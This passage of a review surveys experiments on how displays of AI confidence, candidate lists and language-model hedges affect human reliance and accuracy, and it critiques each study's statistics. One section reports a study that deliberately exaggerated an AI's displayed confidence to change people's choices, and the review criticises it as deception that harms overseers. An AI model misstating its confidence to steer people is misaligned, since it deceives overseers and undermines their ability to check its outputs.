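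The p-value for the frequency group overstates how certain the result is. The test treated 103 disagreements as independent, but they came from about a dozen people looking at 15 images. Some participants switched every time they disagreed with the AI and others never did, and all the answers about one image shared the same confidence figure. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the relation between confidence and switching differed between formats. The relation was significant in only one of the four groups, and the contrast is large enough that a direct test might have confirmed a difference. In a separate analysis that pooled all the groups and allowed for differences between people, higher confidence went with more switching.

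Showing the frequency had another apparent benefit. When people and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, people's confidence rose by 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100 if they saw no confidence figure and by 10 points if they saw the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points if they saw the frequency. A doctor who is less sure of a wrong answer shared with the AI might be more willing to order a biopsy, but participants could not order one.

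Some of the apparent underreliance may have been caution. Participants' first answer was "cancer" in 59% of cases, though only a fifth of the moles were melanomas. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as a false alarm, people should accept "benign" only when its probability is above 91%, so refusing to switch to "benign" at 80% is sensible even when the mole turns out to be harmless. Participants faced no penalties and all received the same pay, so the results can't distinguish caution from a failure to use the displayed probability.

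Cao and colleagues also describe earlier studies with similar results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported in 2020 that showing the AI's confidence as a frequency helped people adjust their trust to its reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. In 2022, Rechkemmer and Yin found that showing confidence as a percentage had little effect on reliance when people also saw the model's overall accuracy.

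### Decimals, colours and sizes

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with traffic lights as ways of showing uncertainty in a task with more than two possible answers. The 104 participants answered emails to a company that sells wifi adapters by choosing among eight prepared replies, which an AI had apparently ranked by how well each matched the email. Next to the replies, 53 participants saw decimal scores and 51 saw coloured lights. The researchers told everyone that the top reply was right 80% of the time, and for two of the ten emails they put the right reply second.

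Overall, people shown decimals chose the right reply 92% of the time, and people shown lights did so 91% of the time. The two groups differed more on particular emails.

| Email | Top two scores | Colours | Right with decimals | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Not stated | Not stated | 96% | 80% |
| VI | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| IX | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

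Markus and colleagues think the colours explain the reversal between emails VI and IX. In email VI, the boundary between yellow and red fell between the two scores. People with lights saw an acceptable reply above an apparently bad one, and some chose the yellow reply although the red one was right. People with decimals saw that even the top reply scored only 0.50. In email IX, both scores were in the yellow range, so the replies looked tied to people with lights, which may have made them read both. People with decimals could see that one reply scored higher and often chose it.

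This explanation holds only if the AI was wrong on emails VI and IX. At one point the paper lists IV and IX instead, but the researchers then discuss the scores for VI as if the AI had been wrong there, and say they don't know why the groups differed on IV. A misprint seems the most likely cause. If the top reply was in fact wrong in IV rather than VI, then the yellow reply in VI was right, and the colours should have helped people choose it.

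Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't show that lights are better when two scores are close. The lights helped in email IX because they hid a wrong ranking. With calibrated scores, a reply at 0.57 would be right more often than one at 0.43, so hiding the ranking would usually remove useful information. An experiment with only two wrong rankings can't show how often hiding the ranking would help.

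The differences may also be due to chance. The researchers tested nine of the ten emails separately, leaving out the tenth because everyone answered it correctly. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 37% even if the formats have no effect. A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0056, and the smallest p-value, 0.007 for email IX, does not meet it. The emails also differed in difficulty, and each had a fixed position in the order and a fixed level of uncertainty.

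Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, tested other visual cues with 147 participants, using still images from three games. People first saw a plain prediction and chose a move, then saw the same scene with uncertainty added and chose again. In Pac-Man, thicker arrows marked the paths a ghost was more likely to take. In a football game, brighter greens marked better places to aim a penalty. In Minesweeper, more vivid squares marked more confident predictions about where the mines were.

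People changed their move 56% of the time in a football game with six targets, where colour saturation showed the uncertainty. They did so 24% of the time in Pac-Man, which had four directions and used arrow size, and 11% of the time in Minesweeper, which asked a yes-or-no question about one square and used transparency. Because each cue appeared in only one game, these results don't show which cue affects decisions most. People also changed their minds more often in games with more options. Some may have changed their answer just because they saw the scene again. No group saw a scene twice without the uncertainty, so it is unclear how often that happened.

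Reyes and colleagues did not score the moves as right or wrong, and they made up the AI's predictions by hand, so their results can't show whether the changes were improvements. Trust rose slightly more among people with negative attitudes to AI (0.39 points on a ten-point scale) than among those with positive attitudes (0.05 points). More experienced players were more likely to change their moves, perhaps because they could combine the new information with what they knew about the game.

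### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Participants | Formats compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | 445 | Prediction with and without a probability graphic | Uncertainty raised accuracy slightly | No measure of how often people accepted predictions |
| Marusich and colleagues, second experiment | 600 | Needle or dotplot, single probability or distribution | No detected difference | Cannot exclude a modest effect |
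| Zhao and colleagues | 50 and 27 | No display, violin plot or question marks | Adoption followed confidence most with question marks, but error did not fall detectably | Each difference between the two displays was significant in only one group |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 | No display, raw percentage, calibrated percentage or frequency | Switching followed confidence only with the frequency, but switches to wrong advice did not fall detectably | The frequency sentence changed the numbers, and the AI was wrong about only three images |
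| Markus and colleagues | 104 | Decimals or traffic lights | Each format did better on some emails | Nine separate tests and only two wrong rankings |
| Reyes and colleagues | 147 | Arrow size, colour saturation or transparency | Decisions changed most with saturation | Each cue appeared in a different game, and no move counted as right or wrong |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers measured different things. Question marks and frequencies stood out when researchers measured whether people accept confident predictions more often than uncertain ones. No format clearly beat another when they measured accuracy or error.

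Both can be true, because a large change in acceptance may produce only a small change in accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model answers questions with two possible answers, making half its predictions at 90% confidence and half at 60%. Someone who accepts a random 60% of each kind will be right 55% of the time. If a better display leads her to accept 75% of the confident predictions and 45% of the uncertain ones, the 30-point difference is about as large as with the question marks, but her accuracy rises only to 59.5%, compared with the 75% she would reach by accepting every prediction.

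To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one in the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, an experiment would need about 210 people in each group. Marusich and colleagues had about 150 in each, and Cao and colleagues had about a dozen. Small experiments can detect large effects, but they will miss most small ones, and their reported effects are likely to be exaggerated.

The tasks also differ. In a two-way choice, every override reverses the answer, but people estimating a percentile can reject the model's estimate of 81 and enter 80. Zhao and colleagues would count this as a rejection, though it hardly changes the error. That may be one reason why adoption changed but error did not.

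Some of the conflict may come from where the category boundaries fall, as with the traffic lights. Zhao and colleagues chose applicants with clearly high or clearly low uncertainty, so a few question marks could separate them with little loss of information. A model in use produces predictions at every level of confidence, including many near a boundary, so question marks might work less well outside the experiment.

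None of these experiments tested the kind of AI now in wide use. They used a linear regression, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and a small image classifier, and two experiments used staged predictions. Participants mostly worked outside their own field. A specialist who can tell when a high-confidence prediction is wrong may use the same display quite differently.

The experiments may also understate how much a good display could help, because participants could not check a prediction or refer a case to someone else. An overseer who could check, and who accepted only predictions with confidence above 80%, would check those at 60% and accept those at 90%. A format that makes this difference easy to see would help her more than it helped participants who could only accept or override.

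## Experiments with candidate lists, stated causes of doubt and wrong confidence

Most displays in the experiments above showed one prediction with some version of its probability. Designers can also list several candidate answers, state why the model is unsure, or show a confidence figure that is too high or too low, by accident or on purpose.

### How developers build a prediction set

Developers usually build prediction sets with a method called conformal prediction, which works with almost any model. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes its simplest version. Developers take cases that they held back from training and whose answers they know, and score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly. They then choose a cut-off that most of the scores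 fall below. For a new case, they list every answer whose score is within the cut-off.

The cut-off is the kth smallest score among the n held-out cases, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the rate at which the list may miss the right answer. Suppose the developers hold back 19 moles and want the list to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Then k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.88, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 12%.

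| Diagnosis | Easy mole | Hard mole |
|---|---|---|
| Common mole | 91% (listed) | 34% (listed) |
| Melanoma | 4% | 27% (listed) |
| Keratosis | 3% | 21% (listed) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1% | 14% (listed) |
| Dermatofibroma | 1% | 4% |
| **Length of list** | **1** | **4** |

The method works because the score of a new mole from the same source is equally likely to rank in any of the 20 places when the developers add it to the other 19. In 18 of those places, the score is within the cut-off, so the list contains the right diagnosis. The main advantage of prediction sets is that this holds even if the model's percentages are badly calibrated.

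The 90% is an average, so it may not apply to a particular list. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) wrongly infers from a 95% list containing diseases B and D that the patient has one of them with 95% probability. Suppose four moles in five are easy to diagnose and their lists include the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, while lists for hard moles include it 70% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90%, as the developers promised, but a doctor examining a hard mole should not rely on that figure.

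The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of held-out cases that the developers might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) notes that, in theory, it holds even for small sets. But with only 19 held-out moles, there is about a one in twelve chance of getting a cut-off whose lists succeed less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 moles, the success rate would usually stay within two percentage points of 90%.

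A list can also omit something the doctor needs to know. The easy mole's list contains only "common mole", although the model gives melanoma a 4% chance. A doctor who thinks missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as doing a biopsy should biopsy any mole with more than a 1% chance of melanoma.

A list's usefulness depends on how well the reader can pick the right answer from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme readers, one who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list and one who picks from the list at random. If the model's percentages for the hard mole are accurate, the first would be right 96% of the time and the second 24%. Someone who saw the percentages and picked the most likely diagnosis would be right 34% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is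 still unclear how useful these lists are for decisions, because the guarantee has no simple relation to people's goals and strategies.

### Lists compared with single answers

Cresswell and colleagues tested candidate lists with 450 people, who named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments or classified names in sentences. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw lists that always had three candidates, and 50 saw conformal lists. Both kinds of list contained the right answer 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the task, but the conformal lists averaged 1.7 to 2.5 candidates.

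On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three candidates (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). For example, they got 59% of the online comments right instead of 55%. Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single candidate.

Nobody in the experiment saw a top answer with a percentage, so this result doesn't show that a list is better than that display. The lists of three also gave no order or probabilities, so they didn't show which answer the model rated most likely, even when it gave that answer a very high probability. A conformal list with only one answer does show this, but a display such as "Benign, 95%" would too. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was correct more often than the people who had its help.

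*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) directly compared conformal lists with other ways of showing predictions. In the experiment, 600 people labeled 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no prediction, the top answer with its percentage, the top ten answers with percentages, or a conformal list built to include the correct label 95% of the time. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy digital damage, such as blur or frost, that was absent from the held-out cases. The table shows the estimated accuracy for four groups of images.

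| Images | Average length of conformal list | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, shorter lists | 8 | Not stated | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Damaged, easy | 17 | Not stated | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Damaged, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Damaged, hard, longer lists | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The lists worked well on hard images, where the top answer was often wrong. The top answer was never right for the damaged images in the third row, so showing it made people less accurate than showing nothing. The lists contained the right label for nine in ten of the hard damaged images, but people chose it only about half the time. When the lists averaged 91 candidates, people who saw them did no better than people who saw no prediction. On easy images, the top answer worked as well as the list or better.

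Across all the images, people got 66% right with lists, 64% with ten answers and 63% with only the top answer. These totals depend on the mix of images Zhang and colleagues chose, in which most were damaged and half were hard. If most of the images had been easy, people might have done best with only the top answer.

The lists were also compared with a weak alternative, since the percentages were unreliable on damaged images and nobody had recalibrated them. The coverage guarantee did not apply to those images either, because they differed from the held-out cases. The lists happened to keep including the correct answer because they grew much longer. *conformal prediction and people* (2024), by one of the study's authors, doubts that designers would know in advance whether this would happen.

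Later work found other problems with long lists. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that lists usually improved people's accuracy, but on two of three tasks they helped less with groups for which the model was less accurate. Making the lists contain the right answer equally often for every group widened the gap, probably because this requires longer lists for difficult groups, and longer lists are harder to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with the sets of labels that several experts had given each image. The lists reliably contained the right class but often added unlikely ones, which a doctor would have to spend time ruling out.

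Some designers would require people to choose from the list. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez in which people did better under this rule than when they could choose any of 16 labels. But *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes later work on the harm the rule can do to someone who would have been right alone. If lists include the right answer 90% of the time, an overseer bound by the list could not choose the right answer in the other 10% of cases.

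### Randomness and ignorance as reasons for doubt

A display can also show whether uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from gaps in what the model has learned. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people treat the two differently. In the first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range and could then revise their estimates. Each range extended between 3% and 90% above and below the AI's estimate. Half the participants were told that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (randomness), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (gaps in what the model had learned).

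People moved less towards the middle of the range as it got wider, whatever the stated cause. The decline was about one and a half times as steep when the cause was ignorance, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The cause had no other detectable effect on reliance. The researchers invented the ranges and used the same rule for both causes, putting the middle further from the true price as the range got wider. People therefore had good reason to rely less on wide ranges, but no reason to treat the two causes differently.

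In the second experiment, another 80 people saw price ranges for 16 apartments. Some also saw separate ratings of randomness and ignorance, from "very low" to "very high". The ratings barely changed average reliance, as people who saw them moved 45% of the way towards the AI's estimate and the others moved 48% (p = 0.32). People moved 88% of the way when both ratings were very low and 18% when both were very high. The two causes did not have significantly different effects at any level. But the comparison is imprecise because Holstein and colleagues set the levels separately for each cause, so "very high" randomness and "very high" ignorance could mean different amounts of error.

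Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference between uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from ignorance. In their experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Seeing either kind of uncertainty made people rely on the AI less than seeing none, and randomness reduced reliance more.

That is probably backwards if the overseer has no information about the case that the model lacks. Randomness limits her estimate as much as the model's, so it gives her no reason to prefer her own. But gaps in what the model has learned are specific to the model, and she may know more about unusual cases.

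Suppose both estimate a patient's average expected cost. The model's ignorance gives its estimate an error with standard deviation m, her own ignorance gives hers an error with standard deviation h, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate combination gives the model a weight of

h² / (h² + m²).

The formula leaves out randomness in the patient's actual costs because it affects both estimates equally. Suppose two predictions have the same total uncertainty, a standard deviation of $5,000. The first combines $4,000 of randomness with $3,000 of ignorance (the squares add), and the second combines $3,000 of randomness with $4,000 of ignorance. If h is $4,000, she should give the model a weight of 64% for the first prediction and 50% for the second.

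The answer changes if the buyer has information that the model lacks. A model without data on the condition of a roof will treat the resulting differences in price as random, but a buyer who has visited the house can use what she saw. In that case, high "randomness" is a good reason for her to rely on her own judgement. The label would be more useful if it specified the missing information, for example "this estimate ignores the condition of the roof".

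Holstein and colleagues measured only how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, so their results do not show whether knowing the cause of the uncertainty helps overseers decide whether to gather more evidence or ask a colleague.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. In each of two experiments, 126 people identified the American city in a photograph, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Participants practised on ten photographs before the 30 that counted.

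In the first experiment, participants got no help in judging the AI's confidence. In the second, a message told them before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they learned the right answers during practice.

| Average confidence | Warning and feedback | Identified the miscalibration | Adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
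| 70% (accurate) | No | n/a | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | n/a | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of people identified the problem. They could hardly have done better, because they never learned whether the AI was right. Even with feedback, ten cases are too few to expose overconfidence, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

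A confidence figure ten points too high or too low reduced people's accuracy by about five points, and the warning and feedback recovered almost none of that loss. People who had learned that the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. People who had learned that it was underconfident should have relied on it more, but they did not adopt its advice detectably more often. Both groups trusted the AI's predictions less than people in the first experiment did, although its accuracy was the same.

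The wording of the warnings may have contributed to this. The example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too much. Changing the displayed percentage from 80% to 70% would have been simpler.

In the "accurate" condition, Li and colleagues matched the AI's average confidence to its average accuracy, then let individual confidence figures vary by up to 15 points. They do not report whether the answers with higher confidence were right more often, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of raising or lowering all the figures together than about calibration at each confidence level.

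With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's confidence in 50 answers, judged whether each answer was right, and found out immediately. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% when the AI was overconfident, from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident, and from 62% to 86% when its confidence was accurate. By the end, miscalibration did not detectably lower their accuracy.

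Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If the AI displays confidence c and the person treats it as a probability v, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change after each outcome. At the start, people treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, the typical b in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9, so people in that group treated a displayed 50% as about 13%.

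People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In the group with this reversed scale, 44% still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

The task was unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew the scale could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone, and participants had no evidence of their own to weigh. They also got feedback on every answer, which a doctor would not get.

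If overseers can't learn the correction, hiding a bad confidence figure may be better than showing it. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people classify noisy images with one of three classifiers. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so either low accuracy or poor calibration could explain the harm. People who saw confidence also saw several candidate answers instead of one, which may also have affected the results.

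### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, distorted confidence deliberately. They started with data on how people had revised their answers after seeing advice about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. People had changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these revisions, then used it to search for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If c is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed confidence d is given by

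log(d / (1 − d)) = α × log(c / (1 − c)) + β.

For example, when α and β both equal 1, 60% becomes 80% and 75% becomes 89%. The search produced a function that exaggerated confidence, with a large jump just above 50%.

The researchers then tested the exaggeration with 50 new people in the United States on each task, and accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. Among people in Britain, the exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

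This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence made people less accurate. The results may differ because the advice was better than people's own judgment by different amounts. In Li and colleagues' study, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 65%, so accepting more advice could improve accuracy only a little. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that made people accept more of it would have helped, even if they got no better at spotting its errors. The gains were indeed largest on the two tasks with the best advice. The "AI" in these tests was the average of earlier participants' answers, so the size of the effect with a real model is unknown.

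Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead people, and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. The deception also directly harms an overseer who can check predictions. The overseer in the earlier example should check anything below 80%, and sees predictions at 95%, 85%, 75% and 55%. If the display turns 75% into 89%, she will accept the 75% predictions without checking them, and her average loss will rise from 0.75 to 0.8125.

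The benefit may also disappear once people learn about the distortion. It keeps predictions in the same order, so an overseer who knew the formula could recover the original figures and would decide as if nothing had changed. People who got regular feedback might learn to discount the exaggeration without knowing the formula, as Li and Steyvers's participants did. An honest alternative is to tell people how their own accuracy compares with the AI's. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but got no feedback on how often they were right themselves.

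## Experiments with language models that express doubt

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can express doubt in the wording of its answer, for example by starting with "I'm not sure, but". Such a hedge is informative only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the model answers "Yes". *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes three ways to estimate the model's confidence. Developers can read the probability the model gave to "Yes". They can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the answer is "Yes". Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as "95%".

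These figures can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability is the probability of a particular wording, so if the model is equally likely to write "Yes" and "It is safe", the probability is split between them even though they mean the same thing. If the model has just written a paragraph arguing that the drug is safe, "Yes" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the argument is sound. Repeated answers will agree on a mistake if the model has firmly learned it. The stated "95%" is text the model generates like any other, and it depends on the model's training and the wording of the request. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research by Miao and Ungar suggesting that models encode how likely they are to be right separately from the confidence they state.

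Researchers disagree about which source of confidence estimates is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites different studies favouring stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among answers. It finds that the best source can depend on the evaluation measure, even when the answers are the same. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pick puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions. It picked the right piece 53% of the time. Its token probabilities averaged 97% and its stated probabilities 55%, so the stated ones were much better calibrated. But they were no better at separating right picks from wrong ones. With either source, a right pick received higher confidence than a wrong one about 65% of the time.

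### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

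The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Someone who is right half the time and always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who guesses randomly among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875, although both are perfectly calibrated. Five of the 15 models did worse than this guesser, but that does not prove they were miscalibrated. A calibrated model that states a probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's higher score shows that it was miscalibrated.

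Calibration also varies between tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models an easy quiz about charts and harder questions about a folder of financial documents. On the charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. On the documents, it still stated about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, so an overseer who had learned to trust its confidence on charts would have had no warning that it was less accurate. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated on the documents but underconfident on the charts (89% stated, 97% right). Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in ConfidenceBench, stated 98% on the charts and was right 84% of the time. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 41 document questions and some of the results depended on how the automatic grader treated borderline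 answers.

Calibration matters most at high stated confidence for someone deciding which answers to accept without checking. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 12 or 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, however, the error was under one point for GPT-5.2, five for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

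Some models are far more overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models tested, the small Gemma-3-4B, was right only 16% of the time. Training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that cut calibration error from 18 points to 10 on questions like those used in training, and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones.

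### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedges, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, but one group had no AI. The other three groups saw a fictional search engine's answers, which were adapted from Microsoft Copilot's and included links to sources. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third saw no hedges.

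The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer was correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Reported using their own web search | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
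| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The group that saw first-person hedges was less willing to use the system than the group that saw impersonal ones.

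Agreement fell more between unhedged and hedged answers in the group that saw impersonal hedges (from 85% to 71%) than in the group that saw first-person hedges (from 80% to 73%). Perhaps first-person hedges made people more cautious about all the answers, including the unhedged ones.

Hedges improved accuracy even though they were placed at random. The AI was right half the time, so rejecting more of its answers at random would not have helped, and people must have found some of the errors themselves. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. However, the total amount of searching did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI, and self-reports are an unreliable measure of checking. People said they had used the links for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked one for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted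 reading the titles as using the links.

The hedges also had a cost. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If the AI is wrong with probability e, a random hedge therefore changes accuracy by

8.4e − 3.0(1 − e) percentage points,

which is a gain only if e is above about 26%. With impersonal hedges the break-even point is about 43%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they suggest that random hedges would do harm if the AI were wrong only one time in ten.

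People who saw first-person hedges were also more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to attribute the doubt to the AI's limitations (21% against 7%), and less likely to attribute it to conflicting sources or a hard question (41% against 52%). People who blame the sources or the question might have less reason to think a search would help.

### Longer explanations seem more reliable

Most answers contain no deliberate hedge, so readers have to judge their reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' token probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right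 one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this error may be different in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so people who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

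In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People gave higher estimates for longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may encourage persuasive explanations when they train models on human preferences, because people tend to prefer longer ones.

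The same experiment varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the model expressed more confidence. To simulate a model with well-placed hedges, the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose hedge happened to match the token probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some improvement was inevitable, because the hedges now contained information from the token probabilities that people could use.

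The participants' decisions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Learning that answer C is doubtful does not tell someone who knows little physics whether to pick A, B or D. It could help someone who can look up the answer.

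### Doubt about words, claims and whole answers

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show people which parts are doubtful. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. People could click links in the answers or search the web before choosing yes or no.

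All four groups saw answers with the same content. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and another saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a stated uncertainty for each. The fourth saw the text with words shaded red, darker where the token probability was lower. Figures in bold differ significantly from those for the group with no display.

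| | No display | Whole answer | Relations between claims | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | **73%** |
| Clicked a link | 56% | No detected fall | **32%** | No detected fall |
| Searched the web | 34% | No detected fall | **25%** | No detected fall |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |
| Correct final answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

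Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Villavicencio and colleagues think the marks reassure readers, because if a few words are red, the rest may look safe. But the sentence "The drug is safe in pregnancy" could be false even if every word in it had a high token probability. Some participants found that the marks helped them decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

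The diagram reduced checking without raising agreement. Both the diagram and the bar made people less confident in their final answers, while marks on single words had no detectable effect on confidence. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the group with no display rated its confidence above 4 out of 5 but was wrong a third of the time. However, lower confidence did not lead to more checking or better answers.

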